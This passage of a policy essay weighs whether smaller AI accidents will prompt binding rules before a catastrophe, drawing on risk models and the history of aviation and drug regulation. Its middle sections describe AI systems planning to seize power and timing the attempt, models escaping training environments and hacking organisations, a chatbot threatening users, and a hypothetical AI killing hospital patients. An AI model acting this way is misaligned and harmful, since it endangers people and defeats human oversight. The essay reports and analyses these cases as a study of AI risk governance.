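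| Exponent a | How much rarer accidents become with each tenfold rise in deaths | Chance that the first reform-sized accident is irrecoverable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.3 | 2 times | about 0.8 percent |
| 0.1 | 1.26 times | about 20 percent |

Learning from disasters is almost always safe if the exponent is 1, but it fails one time in five if the exponent is 0.1. Nobody can measure the exponent for AI until AI has caused many deadly accidents of different sizes. The chance of failure also depends on how much harm it takes to move lawmakers. If reform takes 10,000 deaths rather than 100, that chance rises from 0.8 percent to about 3 percent at an exponent of 0.3.

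Bostrom makes an assumption that resembles a very low exponent. Given a technology that lets an average person kill at least a million people, he suggests assuming that the number is about equally likely to be one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Two of those five cases involve a billion deaths or more. But this assumption reflects ignorance about a technology already known to be extremely dangerous, so it cannot show that ordinary AI accidents follow the same pattern.

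The model also breaks down when the exponent is low. At an exponent of 0.1, it gives about a 16 percent chance that the accident kills more people than are alive. The answer stays at 20 percent if those impossible cases count as extinction, but falls to between 4 and 5 percent if they are excluded and the rest are rescaled.

Three features of AI fit the power-law model badly. One is that accidents may share a cause when many organisations rely on the same AI model. This would make large accidents more common relative to small ones, lowering the power law's exponent.

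The model also treats small and large accidents as products of the same process. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this assumption, writing that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. If capable systems act strategically, a long record of minor failures could yield a reassuringly high exponent but almost no information about the worst case. The model could also overestimate the worst case if something limits how much damage any AI system can do.

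Finally, reform takes time, from 16 months after the Farmington mine explosion to decades for American steamboats. If five more reform-sized accidents happen before the new rules work, the chance that at least one of the six is irrecoverable, at an exponent of 0.3, is 1 − (1 − 0.008)^6, or nearly 5 percent. That is about six times the chance for the first accident alone.

### What sceptics reply

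One reply is that any estimate of the chance of such a disaster is guesswork. The review *Can Big Government Fend Off Human Extinction* (2020), from the Washington Legal Foundation, praises Ord's treatment of natural risks but objects to his estimate of a one-in-six chance that the world will soon suffer an existential catastrophe, saying he claims knowledge he cannot have. This objection challenges the third premise, that irrecoverable harm could come first or with too little warning. It succeeds against anyone who offers a precise figure, but it does not show that the chance is small, because a sceptic who confidently assumes a high exponent has no measurement either.

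The social theorist Steve Fuller, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), disputes the second premise, that AI could do irrecoverable harm. He thinks people are too weak to build anything that could annihilate humanity, and resourceful enough to recover from the errors of ordinary science. History supports him so far, but if an error had wiped out humanity, no one would be left to record it. His argument is also weaker against permanent loss of control than against extinction, because people can recover only if they are still free to act.

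Fuller compares reasoning about existential risk to Pascal's wager, in which the threat of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God, however unlikely God is to exist. The comparison is an objection to how the argument gets from its premises to its conclusion. If a tiny chance of an enormous loss is enough to justify a rule, the argument could justify restricting almost anything. For example, physicists have had to consider whether particle accelerators might create a form of matter that converts the whole Earth, and found the chance negligible. The Pareto model has the same fault. With an exponent of 1 or less, the average number of deaths per accident is infinite, so a regulator who compared that average with the cost of any rule would always choose the rule.

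Bostrom's example shows how far this reasoning can go. To protect a world in which anyone could destroy a city, he describes a system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officers watch footage that software flags as suspicious. He calculates that at about $140 a person each year, monitoring the whole world would cost under 1 percent of its output. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of the hypothesis, points out that Bostrom calls such surveillance necessary only if a particular kind of black ball exists. That correction is fair, and Bostrom acknowledges that the surveillance could help despots. Still, *Democratising Risk* criticises the wider school of thought for treating the prevention of existential catastrophe as an overwhelming duty that may require "exceptional actions".

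Supporters can narrow the argument by requiring more than a conceivable disaster. Chisholm's conditions for acting before an injury, such as naming the danger, would help. Some of the evidence for a specific danger comes from AI developers. According to Bommasani and colleagues, OpenAI warned in 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. A rule on that ability can be justified without assuming superintelligence, but the case for stopping all advanced AI development depends much more on the disputed premises.

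The last reply is that acting too soon could also do harm, whereas the argument assumes, without saying so, that early rules would do more good than harm. The California report quotes an international panel of scientists on this "evidence dilemma", in which early measures may prove "ineffective or unnecessary" but waiting may make it impossible to reduce the risk. Rules can also benefit the companies that ask for them. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) advises taking Anthropic's warning about AI seriously, but not using it to justify entrenching American laboratories or escalating rivalry with China.

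These harms vary greatly from rule to rule. A legislature can repeal a licensing law that proves unnecessary, as Parliament eventually repealed the red flag rule. A world authority strong enough to enforce a permanent ban would be much harder to remove. Bostrom concedes that if people with a bad ideology took control of such an authority, they might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Ord counts this kind of lock-in as an existential catastrophe.

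## The case that smaller AI accidents will prompt rules in time

If smaller AI accidents first alarm governments into making binding rules, those governments may avoid both an irrecoverable first disaster and a permanent authority based on a guess. People in AI debates call such an accident a warning shot, meaning one that falls short of catastrophe but reveals a larger danger and might prompt action.

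For this to work, the smaller accident has to come first, people have to understand what it means, and governments have to respond with the right rules while they still can.

### Why AI systems might fail clumsily first

AI systems have uneven abilities. One that writes excellent software may still misjudge how people will react to a threat or overestimate its own chances of success. Taking control of anything large would require many abilities at once, so a system that lacks some of them may try and fail.

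In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith finds it plausible that AI failures will grow more severe while people still manage to contain them. His examples are AI systems that steal money, seize control of infrastructure or manipulate people on a large scale. People could respond to each failure with product recalls, new laws and international agreements, and a frightening enough failure could lead to worldwide bans that would otherwise be impossible.

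A simple model shows why the first attempt might come too early to succeed. Suppose that several AI systems secretly plan to take power, and that each would need ten years to prepare. Each system independently estimates the time it needs, and the estimates follow a normal distribution with a mean of ten years and a standard deviation of two. The most overconfident system makes the first attempt. With n systems, the median time of that attempt is the t that solves (1 − F(t))ⁿ = ½, where F(t) is the chance that a single estimate is below t. The median is 8.4 years for three systems, 7.0 years for ten and 3.6 years for a thousand.

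The numbers are invented, and the result depends on the errors being independent. A thousand copies of one model would probably all make the same misjudgement, so they would count as one system. Carlsmith also names conditions under which correction fails. If AI speeds up AI development, people have less time to learn from each failure. If safer methods cost more, careful developers fall behind careless ones. A capable system may also wait until it can win, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

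Good safeguards could prevent the smaller accidents too. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, an essay on AI policy, Anton Leicht points out that safeguards stop amateurs most easily. The first group to get past them might then be determined and well funded, and its attack would be correspondingly large.

### How an accident makes a danger concrete

Supporters of this view think people often know about a danger without acting on it. The essay *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives the example of Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. Americans already knew vaguely about the Soviet atomic and hydrogen bombs and a long-range missile test that August, but Sputnik frightened them in a way those had not. Congress passed a large education act within a year, and the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled by 1959.

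Something similar may have happened on a small scale with AI in the summer of 2026. Congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026) called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road", citing incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models escaped their training environments and hacked real organisations. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is an account by someone who had found the arguments about AI risk convincing for years, but had not really felt the danger until one of these incidents, which involved the AI company Hugging Face. That person already followed AI safety closely, so their reaction is weak evidence about the general public. Gottheimer's statement matters more because he can vote on a law, though a statement carries much less political risk than a vote.

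### Drafting the rules beforehand

Alarm fades quickly after an accident, so supporters of this view want the rules written beforehand. A proposal would then be ready when the policy window opens, as the Johnson administration's mine safety bill was after the Farmington mine disaster.

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) think rivalry between the United States and China makes binding international agreements close to impossible for now, but that a crisis could create a narrow opening. They want governments to draft treaties in advance, with agreed "red lines" for unacceptable risks. They would also give national AI safety institutes formal powers to respond to a crisis, define what triggers those powers, and invest in technical means of shutting models down.

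Chatham House cites the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as a precedent. American-led negotiators had fully drafted an amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases, years before governments were ready to agree on it in 2016. This shows that a draft can still be adopted years after it is written. It is weaker evidence that a disaster will lead governments to adopt one, because this amendment passed as a result of political agreement rather than a disaster.

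Others have proposed preparations within a single country:

- The Progressive's *An AI threat looms and we are not prepared* (2026) calls for legislation "on the shelf" and for legal authority, set up in advance, to shut down a dangerous system as soon as a crisis begins.
- More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported.
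- Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, would avoid heavy regulation in the short term while building up the government's capacity to act later.
- *You (Yes You) need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy* advises people who work on AI policy to plan in detail what they will do when AI suddenly becomes the most important political issue. Its author reports that some people found such planning very helpful in responding to the Hugging Face incident.

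Some of these preparations are much easier than others. Anyone can draft a bill and have it ready. But a legislature has to vote for an emergency shutdown power, and a government has to pay for an institute that can use it. Such a power is itself a rule adopted before an accident, so it faces the resistance that the accident was supposed to overcome.

### When a shock leads to an international agreement

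*When Have Warning Shots Led to International Agreements?* (2025), a study in the newsletter *The Option Space*, compares the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the damage to the ozone layer, and the COVID-19 pandemic. It identifies five conditions that help a shock produce a treaty. The ozone case met these conditions well. Chemists warned in 1974 that industrial chemicals could destroy ozone, and industry held off regulation for a decade. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol two years later.

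| Condition | Ozone layer, 1985–87 | A future AI accident |
|---|---|---|
| Existing institutions | The UN's environment programme had already built a framework for talks | No body combines technical expertise with the standing to bring rival states together |
| Clear attribution | Scientists had a specific chemical cause to point to | Investigators may struggle to separate a model's behaviour from careless or hostile use |
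| Cross-border harm | Ozone loss threatened people in many countries | Depends on the accident |
| Political alignment | The Reagan administration backed a strong treaty, and the manufacturer DuPont dropped its opposition | The United States and China are competing for the lead |
| Available solutions | DuPont had profitable substitutes | Draft rules exist, but nobody has a reliable way to make very capable systems safe |

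Three Mile Island caused no harm across borders and led to no treaty. Chernobyl spread fallout over Europe, and within five months governments agreed on two conventions through an existing UN-affiliated agency.

The comparison is a useful checklist, but it can't show which conditions are necessary. It draws five conditions from four main cases, chosen partly because people already cite them in debates about AI. Several conditions also tend to appear together, so nobody can tell from these cases whether a treaty would fail if only one were missing. Even so, AI is far from meeting the condition that mattered most to DuPont, because companies have no equally profitable substitute for the systems a treaty would restrict.

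### Seven tests and an AI-assisted pandemic

In 2026, researchers who support a halt to frontier AI development, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) does, proposed a stricter set of tests for a single event:

- Likely: the event could plausibly happen.
- Timely: it happens while prevention is still possible.
- Visceral: it makes a strong impression on people.
- Sudden: the harm arrives quickly enough for society to experience it as one moment.
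- Unexpected: it goes well beyond what people had already predicted.
- Attributed to AI: people believe AI was materially involved, and nobody can easily deny it.
- Met with backlash: it turns people against further AI development instead of making them want more of it.

They also ask whether a good policy is ready, but leave that out of their grading because it depends little on the event.

Someone might use AI to help create a dangerous virus. This is likely enough to take seriously, because AI has already increased the number of people who could do such work, and safeguards are imperfect. The event would also be visceral, sudden and unexpected. Whether rules would come in time is less certain, since a severe pandemic could occupy governments for years without slowing AI development much.

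Attribution is a much bigger problem. Investigators would first have to establish that people had made the virus, and scientists still dispute where COVID-19 came from. They would then have to show that AI had made a real difference, and the virus might carry no sign of this. An AI company might find the evidence in its records, but it may keep only conversations that its safeguards flag as dangerous. Safeguards that failed to stop the attacker may also have failed to flag the conversation. If the company did find evidence, it might prefer to hide it. A careful attacker could also split the work among several accounts and models, or use a model that nobody monitors.

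Even clear proof that AI had contributed to a pandemic might not produce a backlash, because people would also see AI as part of the solution. Scientists would probably be using it to fight the same pandemic, and governments could reasonably respond by paying for more AI, for example to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

An event that has to pass seven tests can easily fail one. With an 80 percent chance of passing each of seven independent tests, it would pass them all only 21 percent of the time. Across three such events, the chance that at least one would pass all seven is about even. The tests are not really independent, because a sudden event is usually also visceral, so these figures are probably too low for an 80 percent pass rate.

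The list may also include conditions that aren't necessary. The Farmington disaster helped bring about a law even though it was hardly unexpected, since mine explosions had killed Americans for decades. Backlash against all AI development is necessary only if the aim is to stop it. A government that remains enthusiastic about AI could still require DNA suppliers to screen their orders, or AI companies to test their models for biological risks. The case for expecting accidents to bring rules in time is therefore much stronger for rules on specific dangers than for a halt to AI development.

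Leicht finds the same attribution problem in cybercrime. An attack that relied on AI might look like the work of an unusually capable gang, and governments would respond by improving computer security. By the time investigators discovered AI's contribution, the policy window could have closed. He suggests that policy organisations invest in ways to identify AI's role in a harm quickly, which would help after small crimes and catastrophes alike.

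### Who decides that an event was a warning

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern writes in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". His example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users. Some people took this as a sign of worse to come, while others saw a funny bug that engineers could patch, since the chatbot had no way to carry out its threats. Gwern thinks people who promise to worry after a warning shot are reasoning in a circle, because they will count an event as a warning only if it convinces them.

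His objection is strongest against near misses. Gwern defines a warning shot as an event in which nothing bad happened, which makes it easy to dismiss. An accident that kills hundreds of people is harder to dismiss. But a deadly accident can be hard to interpret, and *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) warns that the consequences of a large AI failure may be "neither recoverable nor legible enough to serve as a corrective".

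Holly Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, describes how people might be confused about the cause of an AI disaster. In her scenario, an AI system that controls equipment in intensive care units decides that patients would be better off dead and kills several thousand. Reports come from one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and a grieving family suspects murder. Most people settle on an explanation or lose interest before investigators find the real one.

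Elmore concludes that the public needs a way to understand AI risk before an accident happens. She cites her own reaction to ChatGPT. She already had views on what it would mean for a computer to hold a conversation, so when she saw one do it, she left her job and founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development. Many other people saw the same product and simply started using it. Elmore also thinks it callous to hope for a disaster, but people can prepare for one without hoping for it, and the public education she recommends would be useful even if no accident came.

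Even people who agree that AI caused a disaster may draw the wrong lesson. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that if a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, AI companies could reply that they must hurry to build better AI to defend against pandemics. The disaster would then speed up AI development when it should have slowed it. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the United States similarly responded by trying to move faster.

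Yudkowsky and Soares use the attacks of September 11, 2001, as an example of a shock that served an existing plan. Some American officials already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq, and they used the attacks to justify doing so, although the attacks were largely unrelated to Iraq. Yudkowsky and Soares think politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence if enough of them were ready. But the example also shows that a shock can help whoever is best prepared, including people with a bad plan.

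The first shock may matter more than later ones. Leicht compares AI policy to the Maginot Line, which France built for a repeat of the First World War and German forces went around in 1940. If the first big AI scandal is about deepfakes, politicians may take sides and write laws about deepfakes, then find it harder to change course when a more serious danger appears. *The bottleneck is political will not research* similarly complains that in 2026 the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model briefly drew policymakers' attention but left them worried about the wrong risks.

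### Whether politicians need a disaster at all

David Scott Krueger, an AI researcher, argues in *Warning Shots: A Theory* (2026) that the usual historical comparisons are misleading. In most industries, politicians could wait for a disaster because they were unlikely to be among its victims, but a single AI accident could kill everyone, including them. Krueger expects politicians who understand this to treat AI as they would a possible war with a rival power. He also thinks that job losses, smaller incidents and deliberate campaigns could draw enough attention without mass deaths.

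This is a good reason not to apply the mining record to AI without adjustment. Members of Congress did not work underground at Farmington, so their own safety did not depend on the 1969 act. Some politicians are also asking for restraint already. In September 2026, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI urged the leading companies to agree on a slower pace before a catastrophe happens (New York State Assembly, 2026).

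Krueger's argument depends on politicians believing that the danger is real and close, which many people expect a warning shot to achieve. His best historical comparison is nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had set one off, though the first governments to understand it went on to build the bomb. Krueger notes that both superpowers later said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament but could not agree on the details. Politicians who fear AI for their own sake might support strict rules, or they might decide that the greatest danger is a rival country getting it first.

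## Aviation and medicines: what came before each major safety law

People who want an approval system for AI, such as Mark and Scher, often take aircraft certification and drug review as their models. Both systems grew only partly out of deaths, despite their reputation. The American aviation industry asked for its first safety law and got it before any major airline accident. The bill that became the 1938 drug law had been in Congress for four years when a poisonous medicine led lawmakers to change its contents.

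### An industry that asked for regulation

In the early 1920s, anyone in the United States could build an aircraft, fly it and sell seats on it without a federal licence. Congress had considered several bills to change this but passed none. Much of the pressure for a law came from the people it would regulate. Downs's *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926* describes airlines that faced a sceptical public and had no liability insurance and almost no airports or marked routes. Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover called aviation "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government", a claim Downs considers not quite accurate. The FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a profile of the lawyer who drafted much of the act, also says that commercial interests pushed for federal safety standards.

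A disaster did affect the politics of the Air Commerce Act. In September 1925 the Navy airship *Shenandoah* broke up in a storm, killing 14 people, and General Billy Mitchell publicly accused the Coolidge administration of criminal neglect. Mitchell's allies in Congress wanted a single department for military and civil aviation. President Coolidge opposed the idea. He ordered a court martial for Mitchell and appointed a board under the banker Dwight Morrow, which recommended a small civil bureau in the Commerce Department. Coolidge signed the act on May 20, 1926. The loss of the airship may have hurried Congress, but it had little to do with the act's rules for civil pilots and aircraft. The Senate's version resembled bills that had failed before the crash.

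The act told the Commerce Department to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents. The department issued its first regulations on December 31, 1926. Pilots and owners who applied by May 1, 1927, could carry on as before until July, and those who did not apply risked a $500 fine. In this case, the rules came first. The case also partly fits Stigler's theory that industries seek regulation, although the airlines of 1926 needed passengers' trust and navigation beacons more than protection from rivals.

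### How crashes changed the aviation regime

Under the 1926 arrangement, the same agency ran the navigation aids and investigated the accidents they might have caused. Downs calls this an inherent conflict of interest. In May 1935 a TWA airliner crashed in Missouri, killing five people, including Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico. The agency blamed the airline, but a Senate committee led by Royal Copeland of New York blamed the agency.

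The Civil Aeronautics Act of June 1938 created a new authority with a separate Air Safety Board. It took effect that August, three years and three months after the crash that killed Cutting. The act also gave the government control over fares and routes, which the airlines wanted after years of trouble over airmail contracts. Cutting's death helps to explain the safety board but not most of the act. President Roosevelt merged the board into the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1940.

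On June 30, 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. They were flying outside controlled airspace, where pilots were responsible for seeing and avoiding each other. The government already knew it was losing track of air traffic. An advisory group had reported on the problem in December 1955, and President Eisenhower had appointed Edward Curtis to plan a new system four months before the collision. Congress set up a temporary board in 1957 to modernise the system. In April and May 1958, two more collisions, each between an airliner and a military jet, killed a total of 61 people. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill for a single aviation agency the day after the second of these, and Eisenhower signed it in August.

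The Federal Aviation Agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), took over on December 31, 1958, two and a half years after the Grand Canyon collision and eight months after the first of the 1958 collisions. This sequence fits DeLeo and colleagues' finding that opportunities for policy change open more often after repeated experience of a problem than after a single event.

### A near miss that only one airline heard about

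On December 1, 1974, a controller cleared TWA Flight 514 for an approach to Dulles airport, outside Washington, when the plane was still more than 40 miles away. The crew took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet, and the plane hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same ridge. They reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but nobody had a way to warn TWA's.

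The FAA opened a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, began running the system in April 1976, 16 months after the crash. It works as follows:

1. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of an error or hazard.
2. NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, call the person back if they need more detail.
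3. They remove names and other identifying details, then put the report in a database and send out alerts about urgent hazards.
4. If the FAA learns of the same event some other way, it normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation, provided the person reported it within ten days. Accidents and crimes get no such protection.

The reporting system was set up after a disaster, but it relies on reports of near misses. Higgins, in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, credits these reports, along with data recorded on ordinary flights, with moving aviation from studying accidents to predicting them. In 1997 airlines, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to pool the data, and agreed not to compete on safety. The risk of dying as a passenger on an American airline is now less than one in 98 million. Higgins proposes a similar body for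 AI companies, with a button in every product for reporting unsafe results. But an AI company's customers have less personal reason to report than pilots did, since pilots' licences were at stake and their own lives depended on the next crew knowing about the problem.

### Two crashes of the same new aircraft

On October 5, 2018, President Trump signed a law that expanded the FAA's practice of letting manufacturers' employees do certification work on its behalf. Twenty-four days later a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

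The FAA told pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. In March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia for the same reason, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in a year-end spending package, and Trump signed it on December 27, 2020, two years and two months after the first crash. The law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about software like MCAS, and requires the FAA to approve the company employees who certify aircraft on its behalf. It strengthened an existing regime, but no comparable measure was close to passing in 2018, when Congress had just loosened oversight. The case also suggests that a first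 accident may not be enough of a warning. The cause was traceable, the regulator was experienced and its own estimate was alarming, yet the aircraft was grounded only after a second crash.

### The Potomac collision

On January 29, 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. Aircraft in busy airspace must carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position, but they are not required to carry ADS-B In, which shows pilots the positions of other aircraft. The helicopter was not broadcasting, although it was only on a training flight. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) calculated that ADS-B In could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision (Matt Ryan, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*, 2026).

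The NTSB had repeatedly recommended ADS-B In. It also found 85 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. These near misses were on record, as the reformers of 1976 intended, but the FAA had not acted on them.

The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, and the House passed a separate bill in April 2026. After months of negotiation, mostly over the military, congressional leaders announced a compromise on December 7, 2026 (Walsh, 2026, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*). It would require ADS-B In by the end of 2031 on any aircraft that must already carry ADS-B Out. It would also bar military crews from switching off their ADS-B Out broadcasts on routine flights and require the FAA to review helicopter routes across the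 country.

The leaders announced the final text before either chamber had voted on it. They expected to attach it to a year-end package, and the Associated Press story *Moran celebrates safety reform deal to prevent another DC midair collision* (JC Post, 2026) named a government funding bill as one of the most likely. If the bill passes, its main deadline will fall almost seven years after the collision. Airliners had also collided with military aircraft in 1958, and Congress created the FAA partly to put both under one set of traffic rules, but the military exemption remained until another collision drew attention to it.

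### Contaminated antitoxin and the 1902 act

In the autumn of 1901, diphtheria antitoxin from a horse infected with tetanus killed 13 children in St. Louis, and nine more died of tetanus after smallpox vaccinations in Camden, New Jersey. No federal law covered the safety of such products. Congress had passed a vaccine law in 1813, but it repealed the law and ended the federal programme in 1822 because the government's vaccine agent had sent out smallpox by mistake and people had died.

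President Theodore Roosevelt signed the Biologics Control Act on July 1, 1902, about eight months after the deaths, and its licensing rules took effect in August 1903. Makers of vaccines and antitoxins needed federal approval for both the product and the place where it was made. *History of Federal Regulation*, a critical account of American drug law, calls this the start of a common pattern in which a "shocking event" leads to new government powers. The description fits 1902 well, because the deaths led to regulation where none had existed. But the new rules covered only biological products. The food and drug law of 1906 dealt with adulteration and false labels, so a company could still sell an untested chemical as medicine.

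### What the 1937 deaths added to a bill already in Congress

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, a new drug for streptococcal infections, as a liquid. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze, and the company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance. The product, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed 105 people, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Wax, 1995). The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports that 34 of them were children.

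Selling the medicine was legal. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, explains that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize it only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it did not. If the label had said "solution", the FDA could not have seized it. Inspectors recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons, so fewer than six gallons caused all the deaths.

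By then a bill to replace the 1906 law had been in Congress since June 1933. People usually say that the deaths forced it through, and Ballentine writes that they "hastened final enactment". Carpenter and Sin study the act in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, which draws on the FDA's records, committee files and the papers of the bill's sponsor, Senator Copeland, who also investigated Cutting's crash. The act is a good test of the tragedy narrative because the successive drafts survive, so readers can compare the bill before the deaths with the law passed after them.

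Cavers, a law professor who had helped write the first draft, gives the fullest contemporary comparison of the earlier drafts with the final law in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. He calls the deaths "directly responsible" for one new provision, which barred a company from selling a new drug until it had submitted evidence of safety to the government. The earlier drafts had no such requirement. They would have let officials seize a dangerous drug more easily, but only once it was on sale, and Cavers thought the disaster could well have happened even if Congress had passed one of them. The drafters of 1933 had worked within the FDA's existing role of detecting violations after they occurred. Cavers doubted that Congress would have accepted a broad licensing system, or that the science was ready for one. After the deaths, the Senate passed a bill for safety review of new drugs without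 debate.

The deaths gave reformers an advantage only on the question the deaths had raised, and industry kept winning on other parts of the bill. In March 1938, five months after the poisonings, Congress left drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, ending the FDA's long campaign to control it. The commission's main sanction was an order to stop. Apple growers, who disliked limits on pesticide residues, persuaded a House committee to let any of more than 80 district courts block a regulation nationwide. The House passed that version in June, and only a last-minute conference with the Senate softened it.

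Cavers also questions how much the public contributed. He found that the *New York Times* had put the bill on its front page only once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the act passed, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask about the bill's progress. FDLI's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary* (2018) gives the public more credit, particularly the women's groups that backed the bill, and argues that it probably could not have passed without them. Both accounts can be right if organised groups pushed for the bill while most people paid no attention, but that would not be the general outcry that the tragedy narrative describes.

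Cavers thought there was "seldom reason to doubt that some new law would be passed". Even the opponents expected one and were trying to keep it weak. He admitted to being a biased judge. If he was right, the deaths mattered less for whether Congress passed a law than for its most important section, and the usual account has the emphasis backwards. That section took effect on the day Roosevelt signed the act, June 25, 1938, eight months after the first reports of deaths. Most of the other sections took effect a year later.

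Other medicines had already killed people without this effect. The FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, pointed to deaths and blindness from dinitrophenol and fatal liver damage from cinchophen, a painkiller. Those harms came gradually, whereas the elixir killed its victims within a few weeks, and one product from one company was plainly to blame.

### Thalidomide in two countries

Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide before manufacturers began withdrawing it in November 1961. The United States largely escaped. A company applied to sell the drug there in September 1960, and an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence of safety. The section Congress added after the elixir deaths gave her the power to do this, but it was a weak power because a drug could normally go on sale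 if the FDA did not object within 60 days. She therefore had to keep finding the application incomplete. Meanwhile, the company gave samples to more than 1,000 doctors, and the FDA later counted 17 affected births in the country.

The law that followed began as an effort to lower drug prices. Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the drug industry in December 1959 and in April 1961 introduced a bill to weaken drug patents and require proof that medicines work. By the summer of 1962, a Senate committee had removed much of it. Then, in July, the *Washington Post* reported that Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the American market. The Senate unanimously passed a stronger bill, and President Kennedy signed it on October 10.

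Parts of the 1962 amendments do respond to thalidomide. The FDA now had to approve a drug before it could be sold, where previously it was enough that the agency did not object, and patients in drug trials had to give consent. But the best-known requirement, proof of effectiveness, came from Kefauver's hearings and had nothing to do with why thalidomide was dangerous. Kefauver's patent provisions, which had been his main aim, were dropped. Hooper and Henderson (2024), in *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, argue that myths about the FDA's part in the affair led the agency to obstruct many beneficial drugs for decades. The case for a stronger law was also odd on its face, because the existing law had just kept thalidomide off the American market.

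Before the thalidomide disaster, Britain controlled vaccines, insulin and some other products, but a company could sell an ordinary new medicine without showing anyone evidence that it was safe. Thalidomide caused birth defects in about 2,000 babies in Britain, and around half of them died within months. The government set up the Committee on Safety of Drugs in 1963, and from January 1964 manufacturers voluntarily agreed not to sell a new drug without its approval. Parliament passed the Medicines Act in 1968, and compulsory licensing began in September 1971, almost ten years after thalidomide was withdrawn.

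Britain, which had far more victims, therefore took much longer than the United States to make binding rules. One reason is that Kefauver had a bill in Congress, while British ministers had nothing comparable in Parliament. Another is that Britain's voluntary scheme worked well enough that legislation no longer seemed urgent. A government that counted only statutes would miss the seven years in which British companies submitted their drugs for review without being legally required to.

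### Which laws needed a disaster

The lags below run to the date a measure took effect, except where the table gives the date of signature.

| Measure | Already in place or pending | Trigger and deaths | Reform lag | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Commerce Act, 1926 | No federal rules; several failed bills | No civil disaster | None | Rules came first |
| Civil Aeronautics Act, 1938 | Licensing and certification | Missouri crash, 1935: 5 | 3 years 3 months | Strengthened an existing regime |
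| Federal Aviation Act, 1958 | Divided agencies; reform under study | Grand Canyon, 1956: 128 | 2½ years | Strengthened an existing regime |
| NASA reporting system, 1976 | One airline's internal scheme | TWA 514, 1974: 92 | 16 months | Strengthened an existing regime |
| Aircraft certification law, 2020 | Certification, with growing delegation to manufacturers | 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019: 346 | 2 years 2 months to signature | Strengthened an existing regime |
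| ROTOR Act (not yet law) | ADS-B Out; NTSB recommendations | Potomac, 2025: 67 | Nearly 7 years to main deadline, if passed | Would strengthen an existing regime |
| Biologics Control Act, 1902 | No federal safety rules | Antitoxin and vaccine, 1901: 22 | 22 months | Created the regime |
| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 | 1906 law; bill pending since 1933 | Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937: 105 | 8 months for new drugs | Released a pending measure |
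| Drug amendments, 1962 | Safety review; bill pending since 1961 | Thalidomide, mostly abroad | 10 months to signature | Released a pending measure |
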